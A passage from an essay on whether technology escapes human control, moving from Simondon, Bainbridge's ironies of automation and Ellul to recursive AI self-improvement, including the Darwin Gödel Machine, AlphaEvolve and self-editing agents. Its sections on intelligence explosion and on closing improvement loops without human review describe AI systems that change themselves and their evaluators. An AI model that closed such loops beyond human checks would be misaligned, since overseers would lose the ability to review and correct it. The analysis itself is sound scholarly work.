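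*The Secret Life of Machines* suggests that the contrast between living things and machines is a definition, with "living" meaning able to redefine oneself and "machine" meaning unable to. This would make Simondon's conclusion true by definition, but would remove most of its interest. If engineers built a device that could change its ends, he would have to call it living, and the device could then do the conductor's job.

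A simpler objection is that coordinating machines does not usually require anyone to change their goals, even if only people can do so. The units in the two airliners served a purpose that nobody questioned. Simondon's reasons are therefore a much better argument for having people decide the purpose of a group of machines than for having people coordinate the machines.

### The myth of the robot

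Simondon also argued that people misunderstand the danger from machines, whose ends are fixed. In the notes that Alombert reprints, he wrote that the best calculating machine has less reality than an ignorant slave, because the slave can revolt. A revolt requires a change of ends, so a machine cannot revolt, though it can go wrong in ways that look like madness.

He therefore called the robot a myth. In a 1953 essay, he distinguished robots from automata. A robot imitates a human being, so it needs a spectator who is fooled by it. He counted the ancient statue of Memnon as a robot. It made sounds when the morning sun struck it. An automaton does a job, often by methods that people would find awkward. His example was a computer at the Institut Blaise Pascal in Paris that calculated in binary, which suits a machine but is very tiring for a person.

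In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, Simondon wrote that a robot is no more a machine than a statue is a living being. Educated people do not think that a figure in a painting has intentions, yet they talk about machines that threaten mankind. He thought these people held two incompatible views, seeing machines both as merely useful matter and as slaves that might rebel.

Simondon's remedy was for people to learn how machines work with one another. He compares this to getting to know foreigners (Simondon, 2017, English translation). Someone who knows foreigners only through his own dealings with them is likely to end up with a stereotype, and he needs to see how they behave towards each other.

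Simondon was probably right that people who feared a rebellion attributed too much to the machines he knew. But the bottle factory in Wiener's example ruins its owner without any rebellion, so machines that cannot revolt can still do harm. Simondon did worry about people who build machines to dominate others, though he did not think the machines themselves wanted to dominate anyone.

### His criticism of cybernetics

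Despite these doubts, Simondon admired much of cybernetics. In his 1961 essay, he ranked it with Descartes's mechanics as a way of understanding that began in technology and could apply almost anywhere. He wanted a general theory of operations, which he called allagmatics. *Cibernética y allagmática* traces the theory's method partly to his interest in equivalences between machines and animals. In his 1953 essay "Epistemology of Cybernetics", he wrote that a calculating machine replaces a person by performing the same function through different operations.

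Simondon thought this equivalence had limits. An automaton can regulate itself as living things do, and in that respect it can be functionally equivalent to life. That does not make it equivalent to an individual, who can also change her goals. Classing organisms with self-regulating machines repeats the mistake he found in classing engines by their use. A thermostat and a shivering dog both keep a temperature steady, but putting them in the same class tells us little about how either came to be or how it might change.

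Wiener could have accepted this and still compared them, as a doctor can compare a heart to a pump while knowing that they differ. The criticism works only against someone who infers from such a comparison that the two things are identical. It gives no reason to think that machines must remain limited to regulation.

Simondon also objected to Wiener's idea of information. According to *Simondon Contra New Materialism* (Bardin, 2021), Simondon thought Wiener had taken it from the transmission of messages along a cable, where the message exists before anyone sends it. Simondon held that information arises between two systems and changes them. His account reasonably describes an argument in which both people change their minds, though Shannon's measure was never meant to describe such changes.

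Simondon's political objection has held up better. Wiener seemed to him to assume that a society's highest aim is homeostasis, which means keeping important conditions within limits. Simondon replied that living things use homeostasis in order to develop, and that governments also have to create new norms. Ashby's imaginary government machine, for example, could meet its unemployment target, but it would never stop children from working in factories unless someone had made this one of its conditions.

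Bardin goes further and sees a technocratic ideal of government by automatic machine in Wiener's cybernetics. This seems unfair to Wiener. When the French friar Dominique Dubarle imagined such a machine in a review of *Cybernetics*, Wiener treated it as a serious danger and feared above all that some people would use machines to control the rest. On this point he was closer to Simondon than Bardin implies.

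### The ironies of automation

A quite different argument for the continuing importance of people came from industrial psychology. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied operators of factories and power stations. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make the human part of a system harder and more important. Her main reasons go as follows:

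1. Designers regard operators as unreliable and automate what they can. The operators keep whatever tasks the designers could not automate, and they also have to watch the system and take over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After a long period of watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner.
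3. It also requires knowledge of how the process behaves, which people acquire mainly by controlling it. The first operators of an automated plant may have learned this by running it manually, but their successors won't have.
4. An operator needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment as well. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm cannot do that.
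5. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they may have less.

Watching an automatic system is no easier. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A good control system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so that operators don't notice the fault until it is too large to control. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

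The effect does not have to cancel the benefits of automation. Suppose that a plant has ten emergencies a year and its operators mishandle one in a hundred, so it has one serious failure every ten years. If automation cuts the emergencies to one a year but the operators, now out of practice, mishandle one in ten, the plant is no safer than before. If they mishandle one in twenty, it is twice as safe. Airlines have become much safer over the decades in which pilots have flown less by hand.

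### Evidence from cockpits and clinics

Bainbridge gave little direct evidence about automated plants. She mentioned one plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process to manual. She connected this with the value people place on their skill and on knowing they can take over if they have to.

The crash of Air France flight 447 in June 2009 is a better-documented example. Ice blocked the Airbus A330's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilot at the controls overcorrected, so the aircraft rolled from side to side, and he kept raising the nose until the wings stalled and lost much of their lift. The captain, who had been resting, came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off and had to work out what was happening while the aircraft fell. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing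 all 228 people on board.

French investigators reported in 2012 that the two co-pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speed readings there. This fits Bainbridge's account closely, including the swings and the captain's lack of time. But the design was also at fault. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Since several things went wrong at once, nobody can say how much of the accident was due to lost skill.

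Later studies support some parts of Bainbridge's argument better than others. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited her list and used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persisted. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact after long reliance on automation, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. These results support her third step more than her second.

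Similar evidence now exists for AI. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The comparison involved different patients at different times, so something other than loss of skill may explain part of the fall.

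### Why the two arguments are different

Bainbridge's argument applies when designers automate most of a job, leave the hardest part to people and give them too little opportunity to practise it. Passenger lifts once had human operators, but if a modern lift fails, it normally stops and its brakes hold it, so the passengers do not need to know how to operate it. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. This does not work for an aircraft in flight, which has to stay in the air while someone or something deals with the fault.

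She did expect people always to have a substantial part in automated systems. Her reasons were that automating some operations costs more than it is worth and that the public will not accept high-risk systems without people in them. But both could change even if the fundamental nature of machines did not.

Simondon's claim is about the nature of machines, so in his view better engineering could not remove the need for people. Accident statistics could not establish his claim. A thousand crashes caused by pilots out of practice would show only that people had divided the work badly between pilots and machines, not that a machine could never do all of it.

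The two writers come closer in their practical advice. Bainbridge's operator, who watches a plant he hardly ever controls, resembles the overseer Simondon did not want people to become. A conductor, by contrast, stays in practice by conducting. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, which would maintain their skill whether or not the plant could in principle run without them.

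## Does technology need particular inventors?

Even if machines always need people to invent and run them, it may not matter who those people are or what they want. Technology would then be autonomous in a different sense. People would do all the work, but technology as a whole would follow a course that none of them had chosen. Butler came close to this idea when he wrote that anyone who keeps inferior machines falls behind his competitors.

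### Ellul's self-augmentation

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul put forward the best-known version in a book of 1954, which appeared in English as *The Technological Society*. By "technique" he meant all the rational methods people use to get things done efficiently, so the word covers office routines as well as machines. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, reconstructs Ellul's argument that technique is "self-augmenting". It runs roughly like this:

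1. People in every trade believe in technical improvement and work together to bring it about.
2. Most progress comes from countless small improvements. Once enough of them have accumulated, almost anyone who works on a problem can solve it, so genius matters very little.
3. An advance in one field makes others possible. The internal combustion engine, for example, led to the car and the submarine.
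4. Advances also create problems that call for more technique.
5. So technique as a whole keeps growing, and no individual decides its course.

In *The Technological System*, Ellul illustrates the fourth step with satellites, which are very hot on the side that faces the sun and very cold on the other. To test them on the ground, engineers had to build a lamp that imitated sunlight, using reflectors from the car industry and a condenser from the cinema. Ellul also mentions Alfred Sauvy, who recommended nuclear power as a cure for most pollution but left out its own pollution. A country that took Sauvy's advice would soon need ways to store radioactive waste.

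Ellul thought that technical progress is geometric, so that a larger stock of techniques grows faster. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If inventors can combine any two of n devices, they have n(n − 1)/2 pairs to try, which is 45 pairs for ten devices and 190 for twenty. But most pairs are useless. A steam engine improves a boat but not a violin, for example. A growing stock gives inventors more combinations to try, but they still have to find out which ones are useful.

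Ellul applied his law only to technique as a whole and accepted that any particular technique may run into barriers. This makes the law hard to test. For example, airlines stopped flying passengers faster than sound in 2003, but a defender of the law could answer that progress was continuing elsewhere.

He also qualified his claim. He denied that the autonomy of technology was "metaphysical and absolute", and he told American readers that his predictions assumed people would not pull themselves together and assert themselves. On this view, technique grows like savings earning compound interest. Nobody decides each year how much interest to add, but the balance grows only if the depositors leave it alone.

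### What "out of control" can mean

Winner, an American political theorist, uses "autonomous technology" as a label for any view on which technology has escaped human control. He finds that people who complain of this may have quite different things in mind:

- Technical change is gradually transforming the whole human world.
- Large technical systems seem to run and grow by themselves.
- Individuals depend for their survival on complicated apparatus that dwarfs them.

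A clerk may depend entirely on a computer system she doesn't understand, while her employer controls it very well. Winner quotes Seymour Melman, who objected to the idea that people are captives of their weapons. Melman said they may be captives, "but only of other men." Winner also discusses Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who blamed runaway technology for part of the regime's crimes. Winner finds the excuse intelligible but unjustifiable.

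Winner also noticed that writers on industrialization describe the same events both as a worldwide process that nothing can stop and as the work of entrepreneurs and governments who freely decide what to build. A traffic jam shows how both descriptions can be true. Every driver chooses to take the main road at eight o'clock, but nobody plans the jam that results. The outcome is out of control in this sense, even though the drivers' choices produce it.

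Some writers go much further and treat technology as a new form of life that is replacing people. Winner cites the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who regarded our tools as our successors and saw no reason to regret this. Winner objects that such writers assume what they claim to discover. They describe history as a sequence of machines, leave out the people who made decisions, and then conclude that people play no part. He takes self-augmentation more seriously, because the history of science and invention shows something like it.

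### Simultaneous invention

The best evidence that individual inventors matter little is that several people have often made the same invention at about the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, by the American sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), lists 148 cases, including the calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and a process for extracting aluminium, which Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found independently in 1886. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions become inevitable once the preconditions are in place. In *Social Change*, an analysis of Ogburn's wider theory, Allport (1924) explains that on this view culture supplies the materials and concepts that inventors use.

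The telephone is a famous entry on the list. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for it, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice that Gray was working on a similar device and expected to complete it. Neither man had yet sent intelligible speech along a wire. Both had been trying to send several telegraph messages at once by giving each a different pitch, and telegraph companies would have paid well for a solution. Bell received his patent on 7 March, and three days later his assistant heard him speak through the apparatus.

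This fits Ogburn and Thomas's theory well, because the same industry and the same knowledge of electricity had led two men to the same idea. But it isn't certain that they worked independently. Bell's first successful transmitter used a wire dipping into liquid, as Gray's caveat had proposed, and people still argue about whether Bell knew what was in the caveat. Gray also saw little commercial value in the telephone and went back to the telegraph. Thomas Edison was working on similar problems, so somebody would probably have produced a telephone before long if Bell had not, though it might have come later and worked differently.

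### Whether they invented the same thing

The telephone also shows that who counts as an inventor depends on how we define the invention. In 1861 a German teacher, Philipp Reis, demonstrated a device that sent musical notes along a wire by switching the current on and off. It transmitted speech badly, if at all. Ogburn and Thomas name only Bell and Gray, but Reis was fifteen years ahead of them both if a telephone is any device that sends sound by electricity. If a telephone must reliably transmit speech, neither Bell nor Gray had one on the day their lawyers filed.

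Other entries have the same problem. Under "flying machine" the list has both the Wright brothers and Samuel Langley, whose successful machines of the 1890s were unmanned steam-powered models. For the incandescent light it gives two names, from 1838 and 1846, but not Edison or his English rival Joseph Swan. The dates for one geometrical theorem run from 1639 to 1820, too far apart to call simultaneous. The historian Thomas Kuhn pointed out in 1959 that even the discoverers of the conservation of energy had made rather different claims. Ogburn and Thomas knew about some of these difficulties and admitted that one person's contribution was often more complete than another's.

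A broader description will nearly always produce more duplicates, so the figure of 148 means little by itself. Many of the cases are discoveries rather than inventions. Astronomy and mathematics account for 43, while the final group, which covers practical machines such as the typewriter, has only 13. Two people who set out to build a typewriter can both succeed with very different machines, whereas two astronomers looking for the same planet can only succeed by finding that planet.

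Duplicates do not prove that an invention was inevitable either. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. The chance that exactly k men reach for a given apple is close to e⁻¹/k!. On average, about 368 apples are reached for by no one, 368 by one man and 264 by two or more, so duplicates are common even though more than a third of the apples stay on the tree. If one man had stayed at home, the others would still have picked his apple if any of them had also reached for it, but would have missed it if only he had.

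Inventors crowd around promising problems and try again when they fail, so they probably miss fewer inventions than they would by searching at random. Most inventors are therefore probably replaceable eventually, but it can take decades. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other biologists did not arrive at them until 1900.

The evidence also doesn't show that invention could go on without inventors. Bell was replaceable because Gray and Edison could have taken his place. Burgess (1916), in *The Function of Socialization in Social Evolution*, had already observed that invention is a mental process that depends directly on memory, association and imagination. Culture may determine what there is to combine and which problems seem urgent, but somebody still has to supply the design and judge whether it works. A list of human inventors can't show whether only a person could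 do this.

### Stiegler's reading of Simondon

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler gave inventors a smaller role. He developed his view from Simondon, who held that machines evolve by their own logic, and from the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan. As Feyles (2022) explains in *Two Problems of the Biological Philosophy of Technology*, Leroi-Gourhan observed that tuna, whales and boats all have roughly the same tapered shape, because water resists other shapes too much. He thought the laws of matter guide the evolution of tools much as they guide the evolution of animals. But on Stiegler's reading, Leroi-Gourhan still traced technical evolution to a human tendency, and Simondon did not.

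According to Stiegler, people in the industrial age are the operators of technical evolution and no longer its intentional authors. The technical object has a "quasi-intentionality", which people carry out. For example, an engineer might find that an engine overheats and add cooling fins. She acts deliberately, but the engine's fault determines what she does, and another engineer would have done much the same.

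Feyles objects that this reading of Simondon is too one-sided. He lists six points on which Simondon separates machines from living things, including Simondon's claims about the human organizer and the myth of the robot, and a remark that machines can't reproduce. In Feyles's view, these points rule out the idea that machines have intentions.

It does show that Simondon didn't think machines want anything. But Stiegler wrote "quasi-intentionality", as Feyles acknowledges, and he was describing the direction in which machines develop over generations, which doesn't require any one machine to want anything. Simondon's example of the X-ray tube is better evidence against Stiegler, because Coolidge drew on other research and so did more than carry out what the old tube required.

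Feyles also argues that the relationship between people and machines is asymmetrical. People aren't tied to any particular technology, and have replaced horses with trains and trains with cars. But the advanced machines we know would make no sense without people. He is right about this, but people could still have little choice about what to build next, even if machines depend on them.

His most useful suggestion is to treat the comparison between machines and organisms as a way of investigating machines, not as a claim that machines are alive. Historians could then test Stiegler's view by asking how often the faults of one engine explain the design of the next better than its engineers' aims do. Physical constraints such as the resistance of water explain much of a boat's shape, but they don't explain why people wanted a boat.

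### Choosing among workable designs

Many historians and sociologists reply that the logic of machines rarely leaves only one workable design, and that social groups choose between the options according to their own interests. Winner describes a more general version, which he calls voluntarist. It holds that modernization always has modernizers behind it, who decide what to develop and sometimes impose it on others. They can also meet resistance, as Winner's example of nineteenth-century China shows. In 1877 Chinese officials bought a railway that foreigners had built near Shanghai and tore it up.

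After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate the machine tools that cut metal parts in American factories. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then followed the tape to make more. In numerical control, a programmer instead worked out the movements from a drawing and coded them on tape. The historian David Noble argued in 1984 that numerical control won largely because the US Air Force paid for it and because managers wanted to move control of the work from the machinists to the office.

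Numerical control also had a technical advantage. Some aircraft parts had curves that no machinist could cut accurately by hand, so record-playback had nothing useful to record. This explains the Air Force's interest fairly well, but it explains less well why record-playback did so badly in shops that made simpler parts. The method was workable, and manufacturers later used a similar one for paint-spraying robots, which repeated movements that a human painter had guided them through.

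Ellul answered that such arguments leave out the system as a whole. He criticized the American writer Murray Bookchin for saying that modern technology could support small, decentralized communities. Ellul thought this would obviously be true if people and the world were different, but he believed that people's approval of powerful technologies was no accident. He could have added that both methods in Noble's case automated the machinist's work, and that China was building railways again within a few years of tearing up its first one.

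The disagreement is partly about how specifically to describe the outcome. American factories would quite likely have automated their machine tools in some way, whoever had been in charge, because firms that refused would have lost orders. It is much less likely that automation had to take the programming away from machinists. Ellul's argument is more convincing about the broad direction of technology than about particular designs, which can make a large difference to the people who work with them.

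## What recursive self-improvement means and which systems do it

In Ellul's account, technology grows because people keep adding to it. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Turing during the war, asked in 1965 what would happen if a machine did the adding. His argument is short:

1. An "ultraintelligent" machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
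2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements raise its ability to make further improvements. If people design a machine that is better at designing machines than they are, it can presumably design one better than itself. That successor would be an even better designer, so it could do the same.

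Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, quotes the passage in which Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. That is too strong, because the argument leaves out how large each improvement is. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third 5 per cent better than the second, the fourth 2.5 per cent better again, and so on. The improvements never stop, but no machine in the line is ever more than 22 per cent better than the first. (Myhill's endless line of theorem-provers is another case of improvement without an explosion.)

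### Returns to intelligence

A simple equation shows what Good needed to assume. Suppose a single number I measures a system's ability, which is already a big simplification, and that ability grows at the rate

dI/dt = c·Iᵏ,

where k stands for how strongly present ability speeds up further progress. Each doubling of I then takes 2¹⁻ᵏ times as long as the one before. Let the first doubling take 12 months. If k is 0, the next two take 24 and 48 months. If k is 1, every doubling takes 12 months, which is ordinary exponential growth. If k is 2, they take 6 and 3 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

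Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call the last kind of growth hyperbolic. They point out that in finite natural systems something usually slows it down long before it reaches infinity, which makes the curve S-shaped. They don't know where this would happen in AI research. A few fast doublings would still be enough to put AI far ahead of people, which would be an explosion in the everyday sense.

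François Chollet, a French AI researcher then at Google, attacked Good's assumption in a 2017 essay called "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". He had three main objections:

- Intelligence is always specialized for certain problems and surroundings. He cited the no-free-lunch theorems in support.
- No human being has ever designed a mind greater than their own. Civilization does the designing, with its books, tools and division of labour, so one clever machine would not be enough.
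- Systems that build on their own results already exist and don't explode. Science uses its discoveries to make more discoveries, but Chollet thought it advanced at a roughly steady pace even as the number of scientists grew exponentially, because each field gets harder as it goes on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, replied the same year. He thought the theorems were irrelevant because a machine has to cope only with problems in the actual world. He argued that the brain matters as well as the surroundings, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home has many of the same surroundings as a child but never learns physics. He also argued that people with much the same brains have worked on harder and harder problems throughout the history of science, so that history doesn't show what would have happened if their minds had been improving as well.

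The last reply is a good one, but it only leaves the question open. Chollet's point about civilization is weaker than it looks, since a machine can read the books and its owners can run many copies of it. His point about bottlenecks is stronger. Suppose an AI laboratory has enough chips to test 100 ideas a week and its researchers already have 200. A machine that generates 2,000 doesn't increase the number of tests. It speeds up research only if it can choose a better 100 to test, or find out which ideas work without testing them.

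*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), reports an attempt to measure this. Whitfill and Wu used data from four AI laboratories for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far researchers' labour can replace computing power. In one of their models, labour can largely replace computing power, which would allow better software to speed up progress by itself. In the other, which accounted for the size of the most advanced experiments, the two are needed together, so a shortage of chips would hold research back. Because the same data support both results, the value of k is still quite uncertain.

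### What a system can improve

Much of what researchers call self-improvement isn't recursive. People use the word for at least four activities:

- *Revising an answer.* A language model writes a draft, criticizes it and rewrites it. The model itself stays the same, and the improvement ends with the task. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Huang and others that models without outside feedback largely cannot correct their own reasoning, and sometimes make their answers worse.
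- *Training on its own output.* In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, trains on it and starts again. The change lasts. But faulty reasoning can lead to a correct answer by luck, and the model then learns the fault.
- *Rewriting its own code.* An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, which gives the model tools, memory and instructions. If the agent edits this software, it changes how it does all its later work, including later edits.
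- *Running a research programme.* A system proposes experiments, carries them out and uses the results to decide what to try next. When the research is about AI, the results can go into the system's successors.

Agents that rewrite their own code come closest to recursion by design, because the programming they practise is also the skill they need for the next rewrite. By contrast, a model that gets better at arithmetic by training on its own solutions does not get better at devising training methods as a result.

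Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers into four slightly different groups. One group combines revising answers and rewriting code, as improvements made while a system is in use. Another covers improving the evaluator, which is whatever determines which candidates are kept, such as a test, a proof checker, a trained model or a person.

### Degrees of loop closure

They then cross these four kinds with the degree of loop closure, which is how far an improvement cycle runs without a person performing any of its steps. The survey distinguishes three degrees by who checks the improvements:

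- With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change.
- With a human *on* the loop, an automatic signal such as a test result picks out improvements, and people audit the results and decide what to release.
- In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its improvements without human review.

Nearly all the work they surveyed belongs to the middle degree. They also distinguish "bounded" self-refinement, which aims at a fixed outside standard, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard.

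This scale takes the objective as given, a gap the survey acknowledges. A loop can be closed in the third sense even if people chose its goal, bought its computers and wrote its tests. Conitzer describes a working group that, for a similar reason, could not agree on what recursive self-improvement meant. Its members wondered whether a process still counts if people only supply more hardware, or only approve steps the AI proposes. It seems better to ask which of the designer's tasks the machine performs than to look for one point at which the loop closes.

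As an ordinary user, Conitzer also asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could. The system did so from that one request, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several, with some success. It did much of a designer's work, but the new model was far less capable than the system that made it, so this wasn't self-improvement in Good's sense.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the most rigorous design in 2003. People give his Gödel machine a starting program, a utility function that defines how well it is doing, and axioms that describe its hardware, its program and its surroundings. The machine then works as follows:

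1. It spends part of its time on its task and part on a systematic search for proofs.
2. It looks for a new program p for which it can prove that U(switch to p now) > U(keep the present program and go on searching), where U is the expected utility from now on.
3. If it finds such a proof, it switches to p. The new program can differ from the old one in any part, including the part that searches for proofs.

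The right-hand side of the inequality makes the proof account for the possibility that further searching might lead to a better rewrite. The machine therefore doesn't accept a small gain now if its axioms imply that it would do better to wait.

The Gödel machine's guarantee is only as good as its axioms, and useful proofs are extremely hard to find. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that writes software. A new testing tool would probably help the agent but might also confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. Nobody can derive which will happen from axioms about the model. A Gödel machine may even rewrite its utility function, but only if it can prove that the old function favours the change, so it still starts from a goal that a person chose.

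The idea of the Gödel machine became feasible when researchers stopped requiring a proof that each self-modification would be beneficial. This account is more accurate than the one in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), which says a feasible version "remained elusive" until agents built on language models arrived.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with trial. Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program around a language model, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats these steps:

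1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent examines the record of its own failures on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt 200.
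5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real problems in open-source software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. One new agent could edit particular lines instead of replacing a whole file. Others made several attempts at a problem and used a language model to choose the best.

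The archive matters because a weaker design can lead to a better one. Twice in the SWE-bench run, an ancestor of the best agent scored lower than its own parent before later agents recovered the loss. A version of the system that built only on the latest agent did worse. Keeping an archive is one answer to the problem raised by the Coolidge tube, which an engineer would probably never have reached by dropping every change that didn't help.

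There is also some evidence of recursion. In another comparison, the original agent made all the modifications and progress levelled off early, which suggests that agents that had improved at coding were also better at improving agents. But the scores somewhat overstate the progress, because the system chose its best agents using the same tests that measured them. The best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but only 30.7 per cent on the whole benchmark.

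The language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. It wrote all the modifications, and the system found better ways to use it. The new software also helped other models. The later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, solved 19 per cent of a sample of SWE-bench tasks in the first agent and 59.5 per cent in the best one. People also supplied the benchmarks, the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the computers. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

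### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced, mostly improves other programs rather than its own code. Its user begins by describing a problem and supplying a simple program that solves it badly. The user also usually provides the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes. From there the process is automatic:

1. The system takes some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt.
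2. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code.
3. The system runs each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. Good programs go into a database, which supplies the next prompts.

The database also keeps programs that vary, for example in length, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too soon. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes this part of the method.

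AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in 20 per cent. A scheduling rule it discovered for Google's computers recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve also made one of the basic calculations in Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

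This last result is a real loop, because AlphaEvolve helped to train the models it runs on, but it is a very weak one. Making a calculation 23 per cent faster cuts its running time by about 19 per cent. If that saved 1 per cent of the total training time, the calculation must have taken up only about 5 per cent of it, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. If every generation of Gemini cut the training time by another 1 per cent, it would take 69 generations to halve it.

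A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system to design its AI chips. In two days, the system also found better rules for choosing which data to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. These are the company's own figures, and it had an incentive to publish successes. But the savings are in software already in use, so Google can measure them directly.

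Users have to do more than state a goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which hidden constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what they should have asked for only after seeing what the system did with their first request.

### Stronger systems in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine still used a fixed, human-written procedure to tell each agent what to improve. A second system could improve that procedure, but then something else would have to improve the second system. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore put the agent that does the task and the agent that makes modifications into a single program, which can edit all of itself.

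Zhang and colleagues' system added a memory and a record of which changes had worked. When they moved the improved modifier from reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots to grading mathematics, it still produced better agents. This is closer to Good's idea than a higher coding score is, because the system got better at making improvements. But the models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the way parents were chosen stayed fixed, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown improvement that is unbounded or speeds itself up.

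Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, went on to let the evaluator change. In their coding experiment, the system produces agents that write code and agents that review it:

1. For a fixed period, one reviewer grades the work of every coding agent, in addition to ordinary tests.
2. Meanwhile the system produces rival reviewers and scores them on examples with known answers, such as code changes that people had accepted or rejected.
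3. At the end of the period, the reviewer with the best score on these examples takes over.
4. The system erases every grade that depended on the old reviewer, because grades from two different reviewers aren't comparable.

If Q is a reviewer's true score on the examples, and every measured score is within η of the true one, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

The factor of 2 arises because the system may overrate the new reviewer and underrate the old one. If each score can be off by up to 3 points, for example, a replacement can be at most 6 points worse. If the scores were exact, a replacement could not be worse.

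On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, the best resulting agent solved 82.1 per cent of tasks not used in the search. A similar system with fixed evaluators reached 75.0 per cent. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its lowest effort setting. With the same model and setting, a standard agent solved 68.8 per cent. At high effort the standard agent solved 83.0 per cent, so letting the model work longer raised the score about as much as the search did. Combining the two gave a smaller further gain, with the evolved agent solving 85.7 per cent at higher effort.

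People gave each of the three systems that the following table compares its goal and its computers, and much else besides:

| | Darwin Gödel Machine | AlphaEvolve | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini | Gemini models | Mainly GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Goal | Solve coding tasks | Solve the user's problem | Write code, papers, proofs and robot rewards |
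| Source of the standard | Public benchmarks | Usually the user's evaluator | Benchmarks and human judgements |
| What the system changes | Its own agents' code | Programs for the user's problem | Its agents and their reviewers |

### The evaluator as the bottleneck

Chen and colleagues found the same limit in every kind of self-improvement they studied. A loop can go only as far as its evaluator can reliably tell better from worse. They rank evaluators roughly like this:

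1. Proof checkers and similar formal tools, which accept only what follows from the rules.
2. Tests that run a program, which are reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong.
3. Trained judges, such as a language model that grades essays, which have mistakes and biases of their own.
4. The model's own confidence in its answer.

They think the systems with the strongest results rely on evaluators near the top of this list, but call this a pattern they noticed rather than a measured law. Ashby's argument would lead us to expect roughly this, since his machine also needed a reliable signal that its fixed condition for success was met.

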